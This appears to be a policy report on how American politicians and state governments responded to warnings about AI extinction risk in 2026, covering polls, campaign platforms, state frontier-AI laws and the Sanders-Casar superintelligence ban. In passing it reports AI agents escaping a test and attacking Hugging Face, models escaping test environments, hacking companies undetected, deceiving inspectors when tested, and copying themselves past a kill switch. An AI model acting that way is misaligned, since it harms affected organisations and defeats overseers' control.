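The link with superintelligence was also modest. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 issues in how much it worried people. Its correlation with spirituality was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so spirituality accounts for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences in people's concern about it. The 16 issues and 12 traits gave 192 possible correlations, about 10 of which would pass the usual test of significance by luck, but this one is strong enough that luck is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0001).

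Spiritual people are often religious too, so a regression on a sample of 403 can't easily separate the two traits. Religiosity did have a small correlation with concern about people forming relationships with AI, the danger Grayston discussed with his church. Travis M. suggests that spiritual people may be more inclined to think about moral or existential questions, but admits that "spirituality" is too vague to support much speculation.

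An earlier survey seems to point the other way. In January 2024, the American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults and found practicing Christians more skeptical of AI than the general public, according to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public*. But the survey was about faith and technology, and people can distrust AI as a source of religious guidance without being more afraid of superintelligence than other people are.

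The Clearer Thinking study also has some bearing on what a sermon could achieve. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and the others read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible "end of all life on earth." Across the 16 issues, average concern was only 0.14 points higher on the 4-point scale among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A pastor has advantages over a web page, since his listeners know him and may hear him every week. But if his congregation responds like the people in this study, describing the dangers of AI more vividly will not make them much more afraid.

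## Speeches and platforms: what candidates said they would do

Most of the politicians who took up the warnings of September 2026 promised to regulate or inspect AI companies, and only a few promised to stop them from building more powerful models. President Trump rejected the warnings. In Michigan, both major candidates for the US Senate wanted AI development to slow down, although neither had asked for that at the start of the summer.

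### Michigan's Senate race

Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Democrat, and Mike Rogers, a Republican former congressman and FBI agent, were competing for a retiring Democrat's seat. The table lists the main developments in each man's position.

| Month (2026) | El-Sayed | Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| January | Conditions for new data centers | – |
| March | – | Mocked "fearmongering" about AI and backed the White House's AI framework |
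| June | Public control of AI companies, and an agency to test models | – |
| August | – | One-year halt to new data centers in Michigan |
| September | Pause in frontier research | Slower AI development |
| October | Detailed plan for the pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | – |

El-Sayed began with data centers, the local issue. According to Gander Newsroom's *Abdul El-Sayed releases plan to rein in data center expansion in Michigan* (2026), he was the first candidate in the race with a detailed plan for them. Under his plan, companies would have to protect water supplies and other customers' electricity bills before building.

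In June his platform, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), proposed requiring every frontier AI company to become a public benefit corporation, a business that must balance the public interest against profit. That would change little by itself, since Anthropic and OpenAI both already had this legal form in 2025. More radically, the public would own half of each of the largest companies and fill a majority of the seats on every frontier company's board, by election or appointment.

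If the president appointed the people in charge of AI safety at every frontier company, Trump would have chosen them in 2026, while calling the danger a hoax. Electing them would avoid this, but few voters could judge whether a candidate for Anthropic's board understood the risks.

El-Sayed told Bridge Michigan (*Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*) that such drastic measures made sense because no other industry could "cause human demise to the level that AI is offering." He also said public ownership would not be enough, because a catastrophe could still happen if the public owned half the stock but nobody enforced safety rules. He therefore wanted an agency to test models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs.

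Public ownership might even make a slowdown harder. El-Sayed wanted to pay every American a yearly dividend from the public's share, and a company that stops developing its product will probably earn less. Voters who relied on the payment would have a reason to oppose a pause.

Abdul for U.S. Senate's press release *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) lists 22 proposals, none of which is an immediate pause. The closest is a treaty that would cover AI systems above a certain amount of computing power and include the authority to pause dangerous work.

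His rivals for the Democratic nomination wanted less regulation than he did. A spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, objected to treating AI companies like utilities, saying Michigan's regulation of utilities was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive." McMorrow proposed independent safety reviews and tighter enforcement of export controls on chips. Representative Haley Stevens talked mainly about protecting jobs and competing with China.

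McMorrow had nevertheless campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI well before September. In *The Senate is sleepwalking into AI*, a post on her own site, she described recursive self-improvement and argued that competition punishes any company that slows down for safety. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes a minister who told her that AI was "the greatest replacement" and asked whether she took money from billionaires who steal people's data. McMorrow recalled the minister calling AI an existential threat, but the question was about power and privacy, so the minister may not have been thinking of extinction.

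### El-Sayed's plan for a pause

El-Sayed endorsed a pause in AI development on September 10, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). Three days later he told CBS News that technology was developing faster than safety (*Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*, 2026).

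His campaign published the details on October 13 in *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026). The government would freeze new AI data centers and the training and release of the most powerful AI systems. Work could resume only after independent scientists certified that it was safe.

The plan contains two different conditions for ending the pause. One is that "real safety rules and enforcement" exist, which Congress could achieve in a year or two if it wanted to. The other is that guardrails eliminate "all risks to human safety," a standard no car or medicine has ever met. The pause could therefore be fairly short or last forever, depending on which condition the law used.

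El-Sayed also wanted to permanently ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He defined the forbidden systems as any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control," which is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had already escaped from a test, so a strict regulator could argue that the ban covered models that existed when he proposed it. A looser reading would cover only systems that nobody could switch off, but then a company might not find out that it had broken the law until it could no longer switch its system off.

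The ban on recursive self-improvement has a similar difficulty. Companies already use AI to help build the next model, and El-Sayed objected to AI that "takes control" of frontier research, so somebody would have to decide how much help amounts to control. In June he had asked for a safety review of AI that builds other AI and for limits on how far AI agents could produce other agents, which would restrict the process without banning it.

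His version of a kill switch is more convincing than the simple kind Engagious tested on its focus groups. Developers would have to be able to shut down their strongest systems, and data center operators would have to cut off access when lawfully ordered to. Regular drills would show whether this worked. An AI system might disable a switch in its own software, but it would have more trouble stopping a separate company from cutting off its computers. Cutting them off would not help if the system had already copied itself somewhere else.

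A new agency, funded by industry fees, would enforce all of this. It would inspect companies, block releases and order shutdowns, and dangerous test results would trigger action automatically. El-Sayed called it "cabinet-level" and "independent," though presidents choose the members of their cabinet and can usually fire them. The automatic triggers would help if a president didn't believe in the danger, as long as he couldn't change what counted as dangerous.

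No senator could do any of this alone. A pause would need a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate and agreement from other countries, especially China. El-Sayed was promising only what a senator could do himself, which was to argue and vote for a pause.

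The campaign was a little careless with the evidence. Avachat wrote for the campaign that insiders put the odds of AI ending humanity within a decade "as high as 10%," but Evan Hubinger had said more than 10%. The campaign turned his minimum into a maximum, which made the danger sound smaller.

### Rogers's call for a slowdown

In March, Rogers had made fun of the subject. He told college Republicans that people must be terrifying them with the idea "that AI is gonna kill you, and take your job," which he called fearmongering, according to Raw Story's *Uncovered audio catches GOP candidate falling for fake AI video at event*. Seconds later he admitted that a video of autonomous Chinese soldiers had scared him. Heartland Signal's *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears* (2026) pointed out that the video was AI-generated.

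That month he also supported Trump's plan for a single national framework on AI. In Rogers for Senate's *Rogers Applauds White House AI Framework*, he praised AI's uses in medicine, manufacturing and farming. He said the choice was to "lead the charge or fall behind" and warned that adversaries like China could get ahead.

On August 20, Mike Rogers told reporters that Michigan should pause data center construction. Cama called this "a massive shift" in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026), since Rogers had generally supported the building boom. For a few weeks he went further than El-Sayed, who wanted strict standards but had not asked for a general moratorium.

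Rogers opposed a federal ban and wanted Michigan to stop new projects for a year. That decision belongs to state officials, so the moratorium would have required no action from him as a senator.

Rogers called for slowing AI itself in a post on X on September 14, two days after Dario Amodei's essay. "I believe we must slow down development of AI," he wrote, to let the government and its partners catch up with stricter protocols and guardrails, as Colvin reported. These words leave unclear whether he wanted a law limiting how fast companies may train new models or was only asking companies to slow down, how much slower development should be, and how anyone would know that the government had caught up.

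A slowdown is also hard to reconcile with the choice Rogers offered in March between leading and falling behind. On those terms, slowing down means falling behind unless China slows down too or the US is far enough ahead to wait. He could reasonably have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's warning. He could also have been responding to the unpopularity of data centers in the state where he was running. His statements alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

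El-Sayed's campaign offered a third explanation, that Rogers should not be believed. In October it pointed out that he had up to $2.6 million invested in companies likely to gain from AI and data centers. It also quoted his March remark about fearmongering, without mentioning there that he had called for a slowdown in September. The investments are a fair reason to watch how he would vote, but his call for a slowdown went against his financial interest, since a real one would probably have reduced their value.

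### Possible presidential candidates before and after Coxon's resignation

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president in 2028 whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, and only one answered directly. None endorsed a halt, but almost none criticized the idea either (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*).

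Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticism when he asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He then talked about the electricity supply, so he was probably thinking of a pause on data centers, but the question is just as hard to answer for a pause on frontier AI. If nobody uses the time to work out how to control superintelligence, the danger will be the same when development resumes.

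OpenAI had admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack a month before Axios published these answers, but it took Coxon's resignation to make the contenders take a position. The day after the resignation, Newsom announced new AI safeguards in California, and several others replied to Coxon within 24 hours (Beeton, 2026, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*). That Sunday, Buttigieg said on television that "of course" AI threatened humanity. Saying nothing had become riskier for the contenders, whether or not they had learned anything new about AI.

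Their promises were still milder than Sanders's. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut accused companies of racing to build "a death machine," but said regulation could "easily" solve the problem and allow research to continue. Hubinger's comments that week suggest that solving it would be hard.

Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, was more specific. Khanna (2026) wanted a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes. Companies would have to prove that they could contain a model before releasing it. They would also need a kill switch, and their AI would need human permission to rewrite itself. Releasing an uncertified model would be a crime. He also wanted compulsory insurance for AI agents that act on the open internet, hearings with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers.

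The insurance idea is interesting because insurers have their own money at stake and would charge reckless companies more. It could work well for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It would do nothing about extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim, and a company that expected a large catastrophe to bankrupt it would have little reason to buy enough coverage.

Khanna introduced his list by writing that Anthropic's lead safety researcher had resigned and put the chance of human extinction at 10%. He had mixed up two people, since it was Coxon who resigned and Hubinger who gave the estimate.

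### Inspectors, treaties and committees

At a rally the weekend after Coxon resigned, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who was running for reelection, said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs," prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand laws from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty. He was describing what Trump should have been doing more than promising what he would do himself, although as a senator he could have introduced a bill on inspections.

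Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, gave a speech on AI on September 17. He asked for federal rules that would require independent oversight and more transparency, and that would "prioritize safety above all else." He probably didn't mean the last phrase literally, since that would forbid any release that made the world even slightly less safe. He had already signed an order on how Pennsylvania's government uses generative AI, but it does not control what OpenAI or Anthropic builds. Shapiro admitted that there are limits to what states can do.

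Inspection helps because outsiders find things that companies miss or don't publish, as METR did when it reviewed the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors could also check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Amodei had already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

But inspectors need a way to tell whether a system is safe. Aviation regulators can test a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces it will face in flight. No comparable test exists for a model that is smarter than its testers and may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. If the law required proof of safety, as Khanna and El-Sayed wanted, the most advanced models might never pass, and certification would amount to a ban. If it required only good-faith testing, a company could pass and still lose control of its model. Legislators would have to choose between these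 standards, which Ossoff and Shapiro did not have to do in their speeches.

Ossoff's line about a treaty is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify what countries would give up. El-Sayed's June platform did name something to measure, the computing power used in training. He compared the negotiations to Cold War talks over nuclear weapons. Large training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so other countries could perhaps detect them. Measuring computing power would work less well if developers learned to make dangerous models with less of it.

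Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called on the Senate's Republican leaders to set up a select committee on AI as soon as possible. He described AI as "a true existential threat" because it was the first technology that could both destroy humanity and be controlled by something other than humans. A select committee is a panel, often temporary, that senators create for one subject. Such committees can question executives and publish their findings, but many cannot send bills to the full Senate.

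Gallego's request for a committee may have been sensible, because several committees share responsibility for AI and few senators know much about it. But a committee seems a small response to the possibility of human extinction, and politicians can also set one up to avoid making a decision.

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, combined both approaches in December. She told Time that she wanted an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers, and an end to sales of advanced chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). In a post the same day, Slotkin (2026) proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate, like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. It would be stronger than Gallego's select committee because it could write legislation as well as conduct oversight. In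 August none of the possible presidential candidates had told Axios that they supported a halt, but by December Slotkin, whom Beeton counts among the party's hopefuls, did.

Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, concentrated on workers. He promised a bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for people affected by the disruption. He had proposed much the same thing before the September warnings, in his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America*, with training for workers whose jobs AI threatens. The fund would address the fears that young union members and students described during the campaign. It would not reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, except perhaps by making AI slightly less profitable.

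### Trump's case for leaving AI alone

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that fears that AI endangers humanity were a hoax. He also called himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs." His critics find the second claim absurd, but there is a reasonable argument for relying on presidential power. A president can use powers over exports and national security within days, while Congress may take years to pass a law that is out of date by the time it takes effect. If companies know that the president will step in when something goes wrong, they may behave better even without detailed rules.

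This works only if the president recognizes the danger in time, and Trump had said publicly that there was none. It also depends on who is president, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the warnings covered the end of the decade and beyond.

His positive case was about growth. Americans who wanted to be rich, with "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place," should "let Data Reign," he said, in a quotation that El-Sayed's campaign circulated in *JD Vance Comes To Michigan To Push Data Centers For Mike Rogers* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026). Supporters of AI expect it to speed up medical research and make workers more productive, and a pause would delay those benefits for everyone, including people who are sick now. This argument should persuade someone who puts the chance of extinction close to zero, but someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate would probably accept a few years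 of slower growth to reduce the risk.

The same press release quotes Vice President Vance, who said while campaigning for Rogers in Michigan that he didn't think data centers were "that controversial." Rogers had called for a moratorium on data centers a few weeks before. In the month Vance spoke, 72 percent of Americans opposed having one in their own community.

Competition with China is the strongest argument against restricting AI, and it holds even if the warnings are true. If the US slows down alone, China may catch up and build superintelligence first, perhaps with less care. Some Democrats agree. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, a Democrat, responded to Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centers by arguing that no regulation would stop AI development and that slowing it would let China write the rules for the next century.

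The argument is good against a pause that only Americans observe, but weaker against an international agreement. It also depends on the winner of the race being able to control what they have built. An American system that nobody could control would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one. Two countries that both believe this would gain from slowing down together, but each may still race if it can't check what the other is doing. The treaty Ossoff mentioned in passing may therefore matter more than anything else in his speech.

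The argument that the United States should accept more danger from AI in order to beat China is harder to sustain when it sells China chips, since the same goal is at least as good a reason not to help China build AI. Beeton, writing in a newsletter critical of Trump, cited reports in November that the administration had worked to send hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to suppliers of the Chinese military. Slotkin's proposal to stop the sales while pausing at home answers that argument on its own terms, because China would find it harder to catch up during the pause.

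Trump supported government action on some parts of AI. Rogers said Trump's framework included protection for children online and for communities facing higher electric bills. Trump told reporters that the idea of the American people sharing in AI's success through a partnership between the government and the companies was "very interesting." The Straits Times reported that he planned to meet Amodei, Jensen Huang and other technology executives at the White House on September 29. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the talks were meant to find a balance between innovation and oversight.

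Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was Trump's most prominent supporter in the industry, and he agreed that safety concerns about AI were overblown. He understands the technology far better than most politicians do, but he also sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. People who dismiss Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should be equally suspicious of Huang's reassurance. Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, and its board reinstated him later that month after pressure from Trump, who according to Beeton was an investor in the company.

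### Republicans who disagreed

Rogers had Trump's endorsement but still asked for a slowdown. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing that companies keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Lieu's office. Moran also wanted companies to report dangerous incidents to the government within seven days, a longer deadline than El-Sayed's 24 hours.

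More Republicans broke with the president over data centers than over superintelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium* (2026) described Rogers as the latest of several Republicans to turn against their rapid spread. Stacy Garrity, a candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause, and Nancy Mace had asked for a moratorium in South Carolina before she lost her primary for governor. In August, the Republican Senate campaign committee warned technology companies that data centers were toxic in the midterms.

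These politicians' positions on a local pause are weak evidence of their views on extinction. A local pause would also do little to slow frontier AI, because a company blocked from building in Michigan could build in Ohio. El-Sayed made a similar point in June, saying that wealthy companies would keep pursuing projects even under a moratorium and that communities needed a federal minimum standard.

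### The promises compared

The table groups the main promises by what each was meant to do. Several politicians appear more than once.

| Aim | Who promised or asked for it | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Halt frontier AI | El-Sayed, Sanders, Slotkin | What would end the pause, and what China would do meanwhile |
| Slow it down | Rogers | How much slower, and who would enforce it |
| Inspect or certify models | Ossoff, Shapiro, Khanna, El-Sayed | What a model must do to pass |
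| Compensate workers | Kelly, El-Sayed | How much companies would pay |
| Restrict data centers | Rogers, Garrity, El-Sayed, Slotkin | What happens when the pause ends |
| Leave frontier AI alone | Trump | What would change his mind |

Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Gallego's proposed committee doesn't belong in any row because it is meant to help the Senate choose among the proposals.

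On September 3, before Coxon resigned, five state legislators who had worked on state AI laws, including Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, urged companies to slow down. Their appeal, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), was not binding.

Only the first three aims could do much to prevent extinction. A lasting halt would prevent the danger if every country observed it, but it has the least political support and would sacrifice the most if the fear is mistaken. Inspection is easier to pass into law and would probably catch careless companies, though it may not catch a model that deceives its inspectors. A slowdown gives researchers more time, which helps only if they use it to learn how to control the systems they are building.

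### How many politicians stayed silent

Nobody seems to have counted how many candidates' websites mentioned AI in 2026, let alone extinction. The best available count is by Michael Adams, a user of X, who found that at least 22 politicians had replied to Coxon's resignation post with calls for legislation by late on September 9. They were two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives, and all but three were Democrats.

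The 22 were about 4% of the country's 535 voting members of Congress and 50 state governors. The other 96% were not all indifferent. Newsom, for example, responded with a press release and new state laws. Many politicians don't debate strangers on X, Adams may have missed some replies, and one day is little time to develop a policy on superintelligence.

Candidates in local races had less reason to speak about AI. Colvin described Michigan as one of the exceptions, so El-Sayed's detailed plan is a poor guide to what voters heard elsewhere. In many districts, voters who feared extinction may have had no statement about it from either candidate on which to base their vote.

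## Bills and executive orders: what officeholders did

By early December 2026, American officeholders had done much less about AI than candidates had promised. California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier AI companies, but legislators had begun work on them well before the September warnings. Most of what followed the warnings was studies, talks and bills that had not passed.

The date a law or order was signed helps show what prompted it, since nothing signed before September 8 can be a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation. An official's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because a politician who cites public alarm may have wanted the law anyway.

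### State laws on frontier AI companies

California's governor announced on September 29, 2025, that he had signed SB 53, the first of these laws (Governor of California, 2025). It applies mainly to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

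SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. Extinction would qualify, but the threshold is so low that a company could comply while planning only for much smaller disasters.

The other two laws are similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

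| Law | Signed | In force | Notable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The California and New York laws let a company decide how much risk is acceptable and release a model without anyone's permission. The audits in Illinois will show whether a company does what it promised, but a company that promised little could pass easily.

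New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it. That maximum is now $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Lobbying is the most likely reason for the cut. The industry later spent heavily against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

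Public fear of extinction probably had little to do with any of the three bills. YouGov, asking the same question repeatedly, found less concern in late 2024 and mid-2025, when the California and New York bills were taking shape, than in spring 2023. California's SB 53 grew out of a report by AI researchers whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024. Illinois legislators normally finish by the end of May, so they had probably passed SB 315 before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

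### Newsom's order on oversight and shutdown

Ten days after Coxon resigned, Newsom told state agencies to plan tougher rules. His instructions in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) took effect on September 18 and put no new duty on any AI company. He gave the agencies until November 16 to recommend whether and how to change state law in four ways:

- large frontier developers would have independent verifiers working inside their labs;
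- such verifiers would check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
- frontier models would need a kill switch, which verifiers would keep testing;
- companies would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The fourth change would close a gap in SB 53, which treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to provoke deception. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it to the state.

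Newsom also set deadlines for carrying out two laws he had signed earlier in September. By May 1, 2027, the state must publish its criteria for approving independent verification organizations under SB 813. By December 1, 2027, it must complete the groundwork for a registry of AI auditors under AB 1405. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of this work will fall to his successor, who could withdraw the order but not the two laws.

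The recommendations appeared two days after the deadline. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent testing would cover training as well as release, so an inspector could object before a dangerous model existed. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, which Newsom had not asked about in September.

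State officials would be able to order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would not stop one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

If its legislature turns the recommendations into law, California will have more influence over frontier AI than any other state. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies there. A company could respond to a cap by training its models in another state, but few would want to give up their customers in California.

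These proposals address the existential threat more directly than SB 53 does. Newsom's office warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to "a loss of human visibility into and control of" AI development, which is close to the usual argument about superintelligence. It also cited dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributed the order to growing public alarm and noted that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. In the order, Newsom first described apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that hacked companies "undetected for months," then wrote that these revelations had led many Americans and some company leaders to ask for a slower pace and stricter rules.

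Public alarm probably determined when Newsom signed the order, but the incidents alone don't explain the timing very well. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, about eight weeks before he signed. In between, more incidents came to light, Coxon resigned, and Amodei's essay appeared. Newsom is also a likely candidate for president in 2028, and Democrats had become much more worried about AI since he vetoed the earlier bill. The order's ideas came from bills that legislators had been writing for years, such as SB 813 and AB 1405, which both date from 2025.

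### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the bill in Congress that would go furthest to prevent extinction. They announced it on September 3 and published the text on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than the usual one. An AI system only as good as a competent office worker at most office work might qualify.

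The other definition covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. A system qualifies if it has this capability, even if it never tries to use it. That makes sense for an irreversible danger, but it is hard to enforce because no one can safely test the capability directly. Regulators would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether the model can hack a bank or copy itself to another computer.

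The proposal would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone built.

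People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, a sentence Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means the government dissolves the business.

The bill ties the end of the pause to a new department, so the pause could last longer if a president who disliked regulation refused to nominate anyone to run the department. AI companies would then have a strong interest in getting their regulator running quickly.

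#### Would it outlaw existing AI?

The bill also prohibits six "superintelligence precursor characteristics," traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include an AI system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that frontier models already have some of them. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Schlangen also pointed out that people could be guilty of a crime through recklessness, without meaning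 to break the law.

Casar came closest to replying, nearly two months before Schlangen's article, when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is a good answer for a program that only reads X-rays, which has none of the six traits, but a poor one for a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT, which a doctor can use to interpret a scan and a criminal can use to attack a hospital.

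The sponsors' summary supports a better reply, because it says the new department would supervise the *removal* of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden capability. But the ability to find security flaws can be used either to fix them or to exploit them, so removing it might also remove much of the model's value.

Schlangen's reading seems right for the most advanced models. Sanders might not see that as a fault, since he thinks companies are already losing control of those models. The sponsors would still need to explain what happens to the hundreds of millions of people who use them, and to do so before voters hear it from an opponent. The likely voters who supported the proposal in the Data for Progress poll may not have expected it to affect tools they use at work.

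#### Other objections

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, said a ban would sacrifice faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, responded before the sponsors had published the bill's text.

People in the technology industry objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek such an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one. Casar responded that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument for regulation but doesn't address China.

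Even some people who fear superintelligence did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." But several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

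#### Where the bill came from

Sanders and Casar announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned, so the September panic did not prompt it. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), justified the bill with security incidents and cited no polls. It stressed that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing, and it quoted earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development if their technology got ahead of their safeguards.

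Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a national halt to new data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, while Sanders added that a few billionaires should not decide "the future of humanity." Restrictions on data centers, including Hochul's one-year pause in New York, are easier to trace to public opinion than a ban on superintelligence is, because in March most Americans already opposed having a data center nearby.

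Sanders was trying to create public concern as well as respond to it. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in September (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). In December, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described him as building a political playbook around human survival.

Sanders gave that speech in the Senate on December 2. It had no legal force, since only a president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). By then he was citing public opinion, calling voters' support for restricting data centers "an unmistakable message" to Congress (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The message is less clear than he claimed, since many of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

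The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders plans to try again with a Democratic majority in the Senate, though a filibuster or a veto could still stop the bill.

### Narrower bills in Congress

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement (RSI). He said Congress should not let it continue unchecked "until we have better control on the situation," and thought some Republicans might agree. He had posted "Ban RSI" on X a day after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Given the timing, this new technical evidence is more likely than any poll to have prompted him to act.

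When an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had written with Sanders. Reason found that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Casar, like Abdul El-Sayed, would have to specify how much help from AI is too much. A loose limit would let a company comply by having one person approve whatever the AI suggests.

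Representative Ro Khanna was planning a similar measure. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported on September 29 that he would propose a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a broader bill on the AI industry. This was stricter than his earlier idea, which was to require human permission before an AI system rewrites itself. The September warnings probably influenced this proposal more than they influenced the Sanders bill, since Khanna cited the risk of extinction and had replied publicly to Coxon.

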